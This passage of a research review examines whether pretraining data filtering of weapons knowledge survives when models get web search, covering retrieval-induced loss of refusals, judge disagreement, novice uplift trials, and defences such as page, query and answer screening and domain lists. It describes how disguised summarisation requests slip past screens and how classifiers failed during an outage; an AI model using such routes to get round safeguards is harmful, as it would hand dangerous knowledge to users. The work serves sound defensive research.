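The studies also defined a harmless page differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded related articles that answered even part of the question. An and colleagues checked only that the paragraphs contained no harmful answer, so some still included facts that a model could misuse, such as how police track cars. Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers when it had harmless paragraphs, so 82% is an upper limit on the share that came purely from the model's memory.

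Together, the studies suggest that a retrieved page can make a model's answers more harmful by supplying facts the model didn't have or by leading it to reveal something it knew but would otherwise have kept back. An irrelevant page does neither, which fits the low scores for off-topic and random pages.

Nawal and colleagues looked for evidence that harmful content came from the model's memory, using 100 requests on each of two Qwen models. Warning pages led to a more harmful answer in 26 cases for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. About 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not appear in the page. The researchers then compared a small subset of the answers with what the same model wrote with no page and its refusals suppressed. The answer's wording was closer to the model's own text than to the page in 11 of 14 cases (79%) for the smaller model and 10 of 11 (91%) for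 the larger.

They also replaced the words that named the dangerous subject in the warning pages, but kept the warnings. This restored most of the models' tendency to begin with a refusal. The estimated probability that the larger model would begin with a refusal was 92% without a page, 30% with the original warning page and 81% with the altered one. The page's subject, rather than its warning, seems to have prompted the models to answer.

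It is less clear why a relevant page does this. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses bare questions, doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that instructions to search and summarise compete with instructions to refuse. Neither explanation accounts for the results with off-topic pages, since the models had the same task there. Relevance must play some part, perhaps by making the request look like ordinary research.

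### Automated judges and small models

Other language models did most of the scoring in all four studies, and their scores don't always match. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used three judge models and counted an answer as harmful if at least two flagged it. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across pairs of judges. Their results differed widely on chemical weapons, where Google's ShieldGemma flagged 33% of the answers and Llama Guard 3 flagged 16%.

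The other studies' judges did better in validation. In Nawal and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores agreed with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.74) almost as well as two humans agreed with each other. Yu and colleagues report a similar figure for their judge's harmfulness scores, based on a check of 50 answers per category. An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 only with another automated judge, and the two agreed 85% of the time.

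If a judge makes the same errors on answers written with and without retrieval, those errors should mostly cancel out in the comparison. But there is some evidence that retrieval changes the errors. When Nawal and colleagues screened answers with Llama Guard 3, it wrongly flagged 7% to 9% of those written without a page and 21% to 25% of those written after fetching one. If Llama Guard 2 has the same tendency, An and colleagues' figures overstate the effect of retrieval.

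Judges of harmfulness also don't check whether an answer would work. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judges missed some correct answers because they read like history or came with a disclaimer about educational use. The opposite error is more likely with a filtered model, which might comply with a request but give confidently worded instructions that are wrong throughout. A judge could give that answer the maximum harm score, and a researcher would conclude that the filter had achieved nothing.

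Most of the models were also small and are now old. Larger models seem to keep more of their refusals when given search. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma on SafeArena with and without a Wikipedia search tool. With the tool, the refusal rate of the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 82% to 24%. The 27-billion-parameter model's rate fell less, from 91% to 70%, but that is still a large drop.

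The little evidence on newer models is mixed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety? (2026)* compares four models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, with and without software systems that turn them into scientific agents. Some of these systems made the models more compliant with plain harmful requests, though one, CACTUS, did so only slightly. Another, STELLA, left compliance the same or slightly lower. The systems add instructions and many tools besides search, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval.

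### Defences against the effect

Nawal and colleagues tried several common safeguards. Most of them used Llama Guard 3, which can judge a page, a request or an answer.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Screen the page before the model reads it | Flagged 39% of pages that supply what the request asks for and 19% of warning pages |
| Replace the page with a summary | Cut the rise in the harm score from 0.92 to 0.58 |
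| Give the model only the most relevant excerpts | Cut the rise from 0.92 to 0.88 |
| Screen the answer | Cut harmful answers from 46% to 5%, but wrongly flagged 21–25% of answers |
| Screen the request and page together | Stopped 86% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones |

Summaries and excerpts of a page are still about the same subject, so it isn't surprising that they helped so little. Screening the answer reduced harm the most, but its errors would make a search assistant frustrating to use.

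Screening the request and page together works much less well when the request is disguised. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, the share the screen stopped fell from 86% to 35%. The screen had been relying almost entirely on the wording of the request. The harmful request alone had triggered it 97% of the time, so adding the page made it slightly less effective.

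This weakness is especially serious for a filtered model. Asking an ordinary model to summarise a harmless page is unlikely to reveal dangerous knowledge it learned in training. But if the page contains dangerous knowledge, a faithful summary passes it on, even if the request sounds harmless. A safeguard for a filtered model with search therefore has to recognise hazardous pages and answers as well as hazardous requests.

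Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can also make models refuse harmless questions. The effect depended on the model, the subject, and the amount and arrangement of the harmful text. They reduced these mistaken refusals by adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, while preserving refusals of harmful requests. A biologist whose search returns one alarming paper could run into this problem with any model, filtered or not.

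### What filtering should change

If retrieval adds harm both by supplying dangerous information and by prompting a model to reveal what it learned in training, pretraining data filtering should reduce only the second kind of harm. A model that never learned weapons knowledge can't reveal it in response to a page that warns about weapons, but it can still get that knowledge from a page that contains it. Nobody has tested this inference on filtered models.

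A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Let $w$ be the probability that the model is willing to answer, $p$ the probability that the page supplies what the answer needs, and $k$ the probability that the model could otherwise answer from memory. The probability of a correct harmful answer is then

$$P = w\,\bigl[p + (1-p)\,k\bigr].$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.6 for an unfiltered model and 0.05 for a filtered one, and that a relevant page raises $w$ from 0.1 to 0.4 in both. A warning page has $p = 0$, and a page with the answer has $p = 0.9$. All these values are invented.

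| Situation | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 6% | 0.5% |
| Warning page | 24% | 2% |
| Page with the answer | 38% | 36% |

On these assumptions, the filter prevents most of the harm when the model retrieves a warning page and hardly any when it retrieves a page with the answer. Weaker refusals do harm in both cases, but a filtered model that is willing to answer has little to reveal unless it finds a page with the answer.

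The best evidence for the inference comes from Nawal and colleagues' tests of the two Qwen models. They divided the 100 requests by whether the model could produce a harmful answer from memory when it didn't refuse. With a warning page, the larger model's average score was 4.15 on requests it could answer from memory and 2.25 on those it couldn't. The smaller model averaged 3.73 and 2.40. With warning pages, the answers were therefore much less harmful on requests where the models seemed to lack the knowledge.

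Other results from the same test fit less well with a link between stored knowledge and harm. A model might be readier to answer some requests than others, with or without a page. When the researchers allowed for this, the link remained clear for the larger model but was weak for the smaller one. Warning pages also raised the smaller model's score less often on requests it could answer from memory (16%) than on those it couldn't (35%). Nawal and colleagues attribute this to its scores on the first group, which were already high without a page and so had less room to increase. That is plausible, but it means the test can't establish how much of the increase a filter would prevent.

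Many HarmBench requests also need little specialist knowledge. A model can write a threat or propaganda with general writing skills, which no weapons filter would remove. Only 42 of the 320 requests concern chemical or biological subjects, where filtering should make the most difference.

The calculation also assumes that filtering doesn't change the model's willingness to answer. But in Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, refusal training worked much better after token filtering than after document filtering. They suggest that refusal is easier for a token-filtered model to learn because it only needs to tell words it has seen in training from words it hasn't. They didn't test whether that shortcut still works when a retrieved page is full of unfamiliar terms.

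Researchers could test this inference directly with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They would first have to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same instruction and refusal training, using the proxy questions in place of dangerous ones. They would then ask each model the questions without a page and with four kinds of page: irrelevant, cautionary, related but without the answer, and containing the answer. They would record separately whether the model tried to answer and whether it was right. If the inference is correct, the filtered model will give far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered one when both see a cautionary page, even if it tries just as often, but nearly as many when both see the page that contains the answer.

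## How much risk remains when anyone can search

A filtered model with a search tool can find only what is already online, and a person could find the same pages without the model. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance* that if a search tool can supply the dangerous text, the model probably offers limited uplift, meaning it adds little to what the person could do alone.

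If that is right, the open-book results matter less than they seem to, because a user who can find a dangerous abstract can also read it. But the objection holds only if finding the page is most of the work. Researchers have tested this assumption for ordinary models by giving some novices a language model and others only the internet.

### Trials on paper and on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems that required no laboratory work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task under one condition. Everyone could search the web. The models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini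 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure appears to be an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The gain varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
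|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5% | 28% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens (questions) | 10% | 41% |
| A DNA design exercise | 17% | 78% |
| A long virology problem, with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% |

On the first two tasks, novices with models also beat experts who had the internet but no models. The experts scored 22% and 31%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On several tests, the models alone scored higher than the novices who used them. In molecular biology, the best model got 49% and the assisted novices got 25%, so a novice who copied the model's answers would have done better.

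*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less alarming result for biology. In this study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts, 139 of them working on biology, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

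Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of its scale, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. No biology score met that standard. The standard is strict, so it could have missed smaller gains, but the radiological plans did meet it. Amazon then gave the model further safety training, and when it was retested, the radiological plans no longer met the standard.

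The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a smaller trial by Reflection, the company that makes the open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, nobody worked with only the internet, so the trial can't measure how much either model helps beyond web search.

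### The laboratory trial

Written plans and test answers don't show whether someone can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The tasks were pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Participants were not taught how to do these tasks and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

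The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models causing a large drop in success or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

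Participants with models did slightly better on other measures. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without models (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis of all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

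*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This matters particularly for filtered models, because a user with some training can supply search terms that the model never learned and notice when it has misread a paper.

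These trials used models with weak or absent safeguards. Hong and colleagues used versions without the usual safety classifiers, and about 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Current models know more biology and work for longer without help, so the same trials would probably find more uplift today, at least on written tasks.

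### What a model adds to a search engine

The trials suggest that a model can help find scattered sources, explain technical language, combine steps and correct errors. Filtering affects each kind of help differently.

The best evidence on finding sources comes from the one task in Zhang and colleagues' trial where the models didn't help. Both groups had received the published paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants had to read a paper rather than search the literature. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one task, and participants accidentally received incomplete instructions for it. But it supports O'Brien and colleagues' footnote when one good source is easy to find, because people who had that source did as well without a model as with one.

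This partly offsets a weakness of filtering. In the invented calculation with five facts, a filter did almost nothing when a single page held them all, but that is also when a person needs the model least. When the facts are scattered, a model could save a person a lot of searching, though a filtered model has to find each fact too. A filtered model with search may therefore add less risk to what the internet already poses than its open-book scores suggest.

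Technical language is a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a model. Someone who doesn't know what a method is called can't search for it or follow a paper that describes it. Zhang and colleagues' participants most often rated conceptual explanations as the most useful help they received (35%), ahead of finding information (25%). A narrowly filtered model should still provide much of this help, because it was trained on ordinary textbooks and can therefore explain most of a specialised paper and look up unfamiliar terms. Filtering out a whole field would weaken this ability more, but would also make the model less useful.

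Combining steps takes both general reasoning and specialised knowledge. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a common procedure. Assembling DNA required particular sequences and reagents, which the models often got wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A filtered model would presumably make more such mistakes on filtered subjects unless it found a page that listed the materials.

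Only 12% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study considered error correction the most useful kind of help. But when other language models classified the written responses, they found major corrections 37 percentage points more often among people with access to models. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Filtering should reduce this kind of help more than the others, because a model needs knowledge of the right step to detect a wrong one, and a novice is unlikely to search for a correction to a mistake that neither the novice nor the model has detected. The small gains from browsing in gpt-oss's troubleshooting tests are consistent with this.

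A model also can't replace everything on the web. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Videos show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample clean, which are hard to learn from text. Filtering a model's training data doesn't affect these videos, and people can watch them without a model.

Most novices with only the internet did far worse than the others on written tasks, so the objection that people can get everything they need from a search engine is too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible for hands-on work and for knowledge that one accessible source explains well.

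### The trial nobody has run

The main gap in the evidence on residual risk is that none of these trials compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one or set out to test a filtered model with search. Some participants may have used partly filtered models, since OpenAI has applied biosecurity filters to some of its training data, but the results don't separate out those participants.

Let $I$ be the success rate of people with only the internet, $U$ the rate with an unfiltered model as well, and $F$ the rate with a filtered model that can search. The existing trials estimate the total uplift, $U - I$. The uplift that remains after filtering is $F - I$, and the share that filtering prevents is

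$$\frac{U - F}{U - I}.$$

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, $I$ was about 5% and $U$ about 17%. The filter would have prevented only a twelfth of the uplift if $F$ were 16%, but five-sixths if $F$ were 7%, and the trials don't rule out either figure.

Measuring $F$ would take a large trial. Suppose filtering halved the uplift, so that the filtered model's users succeeded 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling 11% from 17% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 520 independent answers per group. They would need more if each person answered several questions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. For laboratory work, telling a 6% success rate from 12% would take about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

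A trial on written tasks is therefore more realistic. It would also need filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, both good enough to be worth consulting. The *Deep Ignorance* models come in both versions but can't act as assistants. OpenAI's gpt-oss can, but it has no public unfiltered version.

### Wei's account and O'Brien's reply

Without such a trial, the most direct testimony comes from Anthropic, which considered filtering and chose something else. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained in a post on X why the company didn't think filtering was the right defence against chemical and biological weapons.

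Wei granted that filtering has an unusual strength, since nobody can use a jailbreak or stolen weights to extract knowledge a model doesn't have. But Wei reported that removing only text directly about these weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. To make it work, Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relied on classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when somebody finds a new attack.

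O'Brien replied that the experiments behind this account are unpublished and that Wei had left out details needed to judge them, such as how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, whether it had measured harm with textbook questions or realistic tasks, and how much related harmless knowledge the models had lost. Wei also hadn't made clear which conclusions came from experiments and which were extrapolations. What replaced the removed documents mattered in O'Brien's own work, where adding more general biology made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

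Published experiments support parts of both positions. Chen and colleagues measured a modest drop, which fits Wei's account. O'Brien and colleagues' filters worked much better, but in a model far smaller than those Anthropic sells. The filters Rathi and Radford tested grew more effective with scale, but they removed all of medicine, the kind of broad cut Wei thought would sacrifice too much.

Wei's prediction about tools has better support than the claim about small effects, because the open-book tests show that even a successful filter doesn't stop a model from using a document. Anthropic hasn't rejected limiting what models know, and in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* it calls control over that knowledge a "more robust protection" than refusals and classifiers. It describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because every user of a filtered model gets the same fixed knowledge.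 It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

O'Brien's strongest point is about open-weight models. Their developers can't rely on a classifier as Anthropic does, because users can run the model without it. Filtering training data may still be better than the alternatives for them, even if it only partly works and Wei is right about its limits.

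### Does good monitoring make filtering redundant?

Wei's point about tools leads to a stronger argument against filtering the training data of hosted models. A filtered model with search can look up the knowledge it lacks, so the host needs a system that detects dangerous answers. That system would stop a dangerous answer whether the model learned it in training or looked it up, so according to this argument, a host that has one no longer needs to filter the training data.

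This would be right if monitoring were close to perfect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Classifiers can also fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

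A filtered model would still have lacked the removed knowledge for all eleven months of the outage, because an outage like that doesn't change what a model learned in training. If the platforms had also offered web search, people could have retrieved that knowledge without the classifiers intervening, so a filter would have helped most in conversations without tools. Conversely, a filter may miss a set of documents that a classifier later recognises in an answer. Because the two safeguards have different weaknesses, using both protects better than using either alone, provided that the same trick doesn't defeat both.

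Filtering also changes where the dangerous knowledge comes from. An unfiltered model can answer from memory after one disguised question, which leaves the host only the question, any visible reasoning and the answer to inspect. A filtered model must send queries and read pages, and the host can record and screen these too. To see how much this could help, let $k$ be the chance that the model can answer from memory, $s$ the chance that search supplies the answer, $c$ the share of dangerous pages that the host blocks, and $m$ the share of dangerous answers that the final screen misses. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests that get past the model's refusals, the number that produce a dangerous answer for the user is

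$$1000\,m\,\bigl[k + (1-k)\,s\,(1-c)\bigr].$$

The table uses the invented values from the five-fact calculation, with $k$ at 0.6 for the unfiltered model and 0.05 for the filtered one, and $s$ at 0.504. It also assumes that the final screen misses 2% of dangerous answers. The 39% for page screening is the share of harmful pages that Llama Guard 3 caught in Nawal and colleagues' tests.

| Invented case | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
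|---|---|---|
| No search | 12 | 1 |
| Search, no page screening | 16 | 11 |
| Search, host blocks 39% of dangerous pages | 14 | 7 |
| Search, host blocks 90% of dangerous pages | 12 | 2 |

Page screening does little for the unfiltered model, which can answer most of the requests without retrieving a page. For the filtered model, blocking 90% of dangerous pages removes most of the harm that search added. Good page screening therefore makes filtering the training data more valuable, contrary to the argument that it makes filtering redundant.

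The calculation assumes that the screens' mistakes are independent of one another. In practice, a page that discusses a dangerous subject in harmless-sounding language might get past the page screen and lead to an answer that gets past the final screen. If the two screens often missed the same material, page screening would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests. If the final screen missed only one answer in a million, the differences between the columns would be too small to matter, as the redundancy argument implies.

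Search records also help detect misuse afterward. A single odd question is weak evidence about a user, but a week of queries that add up to a dangerous procedure is much stronger evidence. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts in 2026 after finding several attempts to use its models for biological research that could aid weapons development. The company found these cases by monitoring how people used its service, which it can do whether or not it filters its training data. Filtering makes this monitoring easier because the model has to search for more of the information it needs.

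Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on its breadth. A narrow filter removes little useful knowledge, so a host could reasonably add it to classifiers as a second safeguard. The argument that filtering is redundant is more persuasive against a filter that removes large parts of biology, since the host would be giving up useful science for protection that its classifiers mostly provide already.

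### Residual risk in four deployments

The remaining risk depends mainly on who chooses the documents and who can see the searches. Without tools, a filtered model can still use a document the user pastes in, but that user already has the document. A curated document store is similarly safe if its owner checks it for hazardous papers. If the store is a general scientific library, its risk is closer to that of web search.

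On a hosted service with web search, most of the protection comes from the host's refusals and screening. Filtering the training data still matters when the dangerous knowledge is scattered across many sources, when only an informed model would notice an error, and when the screening classifiers fail. Developers can reduce the filter's harm to scientific work by giving registered specialists a separate model.

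A person who runs an open-weight model privately faces none of that screening and can combine search with fine-tuning. No defence tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood that combination. The filter can still slow this person down where good documents are hard to find, and it makes putting the knowledge back into the weights more expensive.

That person could also download a different model. Reflection tested Beam and twelve other open-weight models, without tools, on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. All thirteen scored between 48% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for experts. One was gpt-oss, so even a model whose developer reports filtering can contain a lot of this knowledge. Even without tampering, ten of the thirteen refused at most 36% of high-risk biology requests. While such models are available, filtering one more reduces the risk from that model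 but has less effect on the total risk.

The ratings below compare a well-filtered model with the same model unfiltered. "Low" means the filter prevents most of the added risk, and "high" means it prevents little. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, since no trial has measured uplift from a filtered model in any of these deployments.

| Deployment | How the model can get the missing knowledge | Other safeguards | Residual risk |
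|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no tools | From text the filter missed, or a document the user supplies | Refusals; the host screens prompts and answers | Low, if the filter works |
| Hosted, curated store | From hazardous documents that the owner failed to exclude | The owner checks documents and logs queries; refusals and screening | Low for a small, checked store; moderate for a broad scientific library |
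| Hosted, web search | From any public page that the search tool finds | The host can screen queries, pages and answers, and ban users | Moderate; high if screening is weak |
| Self-run open weights with search | From any page or private document, or through fine-tuning | None that the developer can enforce; a search service may block some queries | High for knowledge that is easy to find; moderate where it is scattered or poorly documented |

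## Controlling which sources reach the model

A company that hosts a filtered model with web search can control what the model reads by filtering the search index, limiting which sites the model may open, and screening queries and the pages they return. It can also screen the model's answer before the user sees it.

In this example, medical facts again stand in for the dangerous knowledge, and the model was trained without medicine. A user asks how long a drug stays in the blood, and the model searches for the figure. The table shows what each control could do about this request.

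| Control | Stops the figure if | Misses it if | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index filter | The paper reporting it never enters the index | The filter overlooks the paper, or another paper repeats the figure | Reading anything else in the removed papers |
| Site list | Only excluded sites publish it | A permitted site publishes or copies it | Everything else on the excluded sites |
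| Query screen | The query asks for it openly | The query is vague, or the user supplies a page address | News, history and policy research that uses the same words |
| Page screen | The classifier recognises every page that contains it | One page gets through | Reading pages that look dangerous but aren't |
| Answer screen | The answer states it | The answer disguises it or only links to the paper | Legitimate questions close to the line |

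Index filters and site lists take effect before anyone asks a question, so they apply equally to a pharmacist and a poisoner. Screens on queries, pages and answers can take the conversation into account, but they have to work within seconds.

### Running the training filter on the index

The most direct way to keep search consistent with training is to run the training filter on every document before it enters the search index. Let $f(d)$ be the filter's estimate of the probability that document $d$ is unsafe, and let $\tau$ be the threshold the developer used for the training text. The index then keeps only

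$$\{\, d : f(d) < \tau \,\}.$$

Search must not return any document that the developer would have removed from training. If the search filter is looser than the training filter, the model can read documents that the developer considered too dangerous for it to learn from. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if one team tightened the training filter for a new model while another team kept running the old search index.

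An index is also easier to correct than a model. A developer who finds a better classifier can rescan the index and delete documents the old classifier missed, but removing those documents from the training text means training a new model. The index needs regular rescanning anyway, because it takes in papers published after the model's training ended.

A filter that missed a certain kind of paper in the training data will also miss it in the search index, so using the same filter for both adds no independent check. The model may already have learned something from such papers, but the exact text is more useful to it than imprecise recall.

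General science papers are the main difficulty in filtering sources. A training filter can tolerate many false alarms, because if it wrongly removes a harmless document, the model can usually learn the same things from others. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such false alarms from their keyword screen. Someone using a search tool, however, often wants one particular paper that no other document in the index can replace.

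Dangerous papers are also rare, so even a good filter removes many more harmless papers than dangerous ones. Suppose a library has a million papers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the filter catches 95% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented. The filter removes 950 dangerous papers and 19,980 harmless ones, or 21 harmless papers for each dangerous one. The harmless papers removed are only 2% of the library, but they would be concentrated in fields close to the dangerous topics. If nearly all of them came from a field with 50,000 papers, researchers in that field would lose about two-fifths of its literature.

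Many papers also mix hazardous and harmless content. A vaccine study might have one page of hazardous method among twenty pages of harmless results. Retrieval systems already cut documents into chunks, so a host could remove only the hazardous chunks. But a 100-word chunk can look harmless without the pages around it, and a classifier trained on whole documents may judge short extracts badly. Scoring each chunk together with its neighbours would help, but not when a method is scattered over several papers that are each harmless alone.

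### Approved and blocked sites

A list of approved or blocked sites limits what a model can retrieve without anyone having to judge individual documents. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such lists to customers who build products on their models. OpenAI allows up to 100 approved domains or up to 100 blocked ones, including their subdomains, according to its developer documentation. Anthropic's API, described in *Server tools*, has similar lists and rejects requests that use both kinds at once.

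The main difference between the two kinds of list is that an approved list excludes sites nobody has considered, while a blocked list admits them. With a blocked list, if someone copies a page from a blocked site to a new address, the model can read the copy until the host finds it. An approved list also excludes small laboratories' pages, new journals and most of the rest of the web, so it suits a narrow product, such as an assistant that explains drug labels. A blocked list is more practical for general search, but it can do little more than exclude known sources.

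A model limited to reputable sites can still retrieve dangerous science. A large publisher may carry vaccine trials and the occasional hazardous method under the same domain. Reputable sites are also more accurate, so a dangerous paper found there is more likely to be correct. Search agents in *DeepStress* did very badly when their sources were false, but they would seldom encounter false sources on an approved list of good journals.

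Two tools can apply the same list of blocked or approved sites differently. Anthropic's search tool accepts an entry for part of a site, such as a blog on a larger domain. Its web fetch tool, which opens a given address, compares only the domain, so an entry that includes a path never matches. If a customer blocks the blog in both tools, it won't appear in search results, but the model can still open it from a link. If the customer approves the blog with the same kind of entry, the fetch tool won't open it.

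Filters can also fail outright. In a forum post, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, an OpenAI customer reports finding blocked domains among the sources for 13 of 213 test requests, about 6%. One customer's tests of one small model don't establish a failure rate for the service. Customers can check whether their own filters work, because OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, including those it doesn't cite.

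### A reviewed snapshot or the live web

A host could also have the model search a snapshot, a fixed and reviewed copy of a library or part of the web. A snapshot doesn't change between releases, so safety tests on it remain valid until the next release. The host screens each document only once, however many people read it, so it can use a slow, thorough classifier or even human review. On the live web, a page can change after the host has checked it, and new pages appear constantly.

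The snapshot lacks papers published after it was made, and it may still include a study that a journal has since corrected or retracted. In a field such as outbreak response, a month's delay could make the tool useless.

Some hosts already answer searches from their own copies of the web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* (2026) describes a setting that limits ChatGPT to pages OpenAI has already indexed or saved. The setting is for organisations, including some in education, healthcare and government. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, by default answers web searches on its Bedrock platform using only its own index and cache.

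The saved pages aren't reviewed snapshots. OpenAI updates some quickly, promises no schedule for any particular page and can't always show when it saved one. It offers the setting mainly to organisations that want to limit how much they send to outside search companies. It warns that saved pages can still contain errors or malicious instructions, but doesn't mention removing dangerous science. Still, a host that controls its own index can run the training filter on it, unlike a host that passes queries to an outside search engine.

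A host could also reserve the snapshot for the filtered subjects. A topic classifier would send biology queries to the reviewed snapshot and let the model search the live web for everything else. In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier for ChatGPT agent, its 2025 browsing product, caught 96% of biology content, but 26% of what it flagged wasn't about biology. Such false alarms would do little harm here, because someone whose football query went to the snapshot would get an old or incomplete answer instead of a refusal. The missed 4% matters more, because those biology queries would go to the live web, so the host would still need to screen pages.

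### Screening queries

Screening a query can stop a search before any dangerous text reaches the model. OpenAI monitors all ChatGPT agent traffic, scanning user messages, calls to external tools and final answers. A web search is a call to an external tool, so the scanning presumably covers search queries.

A six-word query reveals little about its purpose, since a student, a journalist and an attacker might all type the same one. A filtered model's queries are even harder to screen, because they may look vague and innocent until the first results supply the field's vocabulary. A screen that checks the whole series of queries along with the user's request is more likely to catch a dangerous search. No query screen will help if the user gives the model the address of a page.

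### SafeSearch

A developer can also train the model to search more safely. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how search affected four small open-weight models. Each model responded to harmful requests without documents, with documents fetched automatically, and as a search agent that could make up to three searches. The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, and the documents came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of responses that another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged harmful.

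| Model | No search | Automatic retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

Zhan and colleagues say search agents produce up to twice as much harmful output as their base models. This fits Qwen2.5-7B, but the Mistral model's rate rose almost sixfold from a low starting point, and the largest Qwen model got no worse. Automatic retrieval usually led to more harmful output than letting the agent run its own searches, probably because an agent can decide not to search.

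Training the agents to answer ordinary questions more accurately, with no attention to safety, made them more dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter agent's rate on StrongREJECT rose from 27.3% to 36.3%, and it searched more often. Answers to direct requests were most often harmful when the agent had sent at least one unsafe query.

SafeSearch therefore rewards safe queries as well as good answers. Zhan and colleagues mixed 79,168 ordinary questions, for which the agent earned a reward by answering correctly, with 12,204 instructions from a safety dataset. Leaving out a scaling factor and a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward for each safety example is

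$$r = s + 0.01 \sum_{t=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t),$$

where $n$ is the number of searches. The answer's score, $s$, is −1.5 if a judge model considers the answer unsafe, and otherwise runs from 1 to 4 according to how helpful it is. A bare refusal scores 1, and a safe answer that fully addresses the question scores 4. The value $v(q_t)$ is 1 if the judge considers query $q_t$ safe and −3.5 if it doesn't. An unsafe first query therefore costs more than three safe queries can earn together. The query term is small, but it is credited to the query itself, which helps the agent learn which step went wrong.

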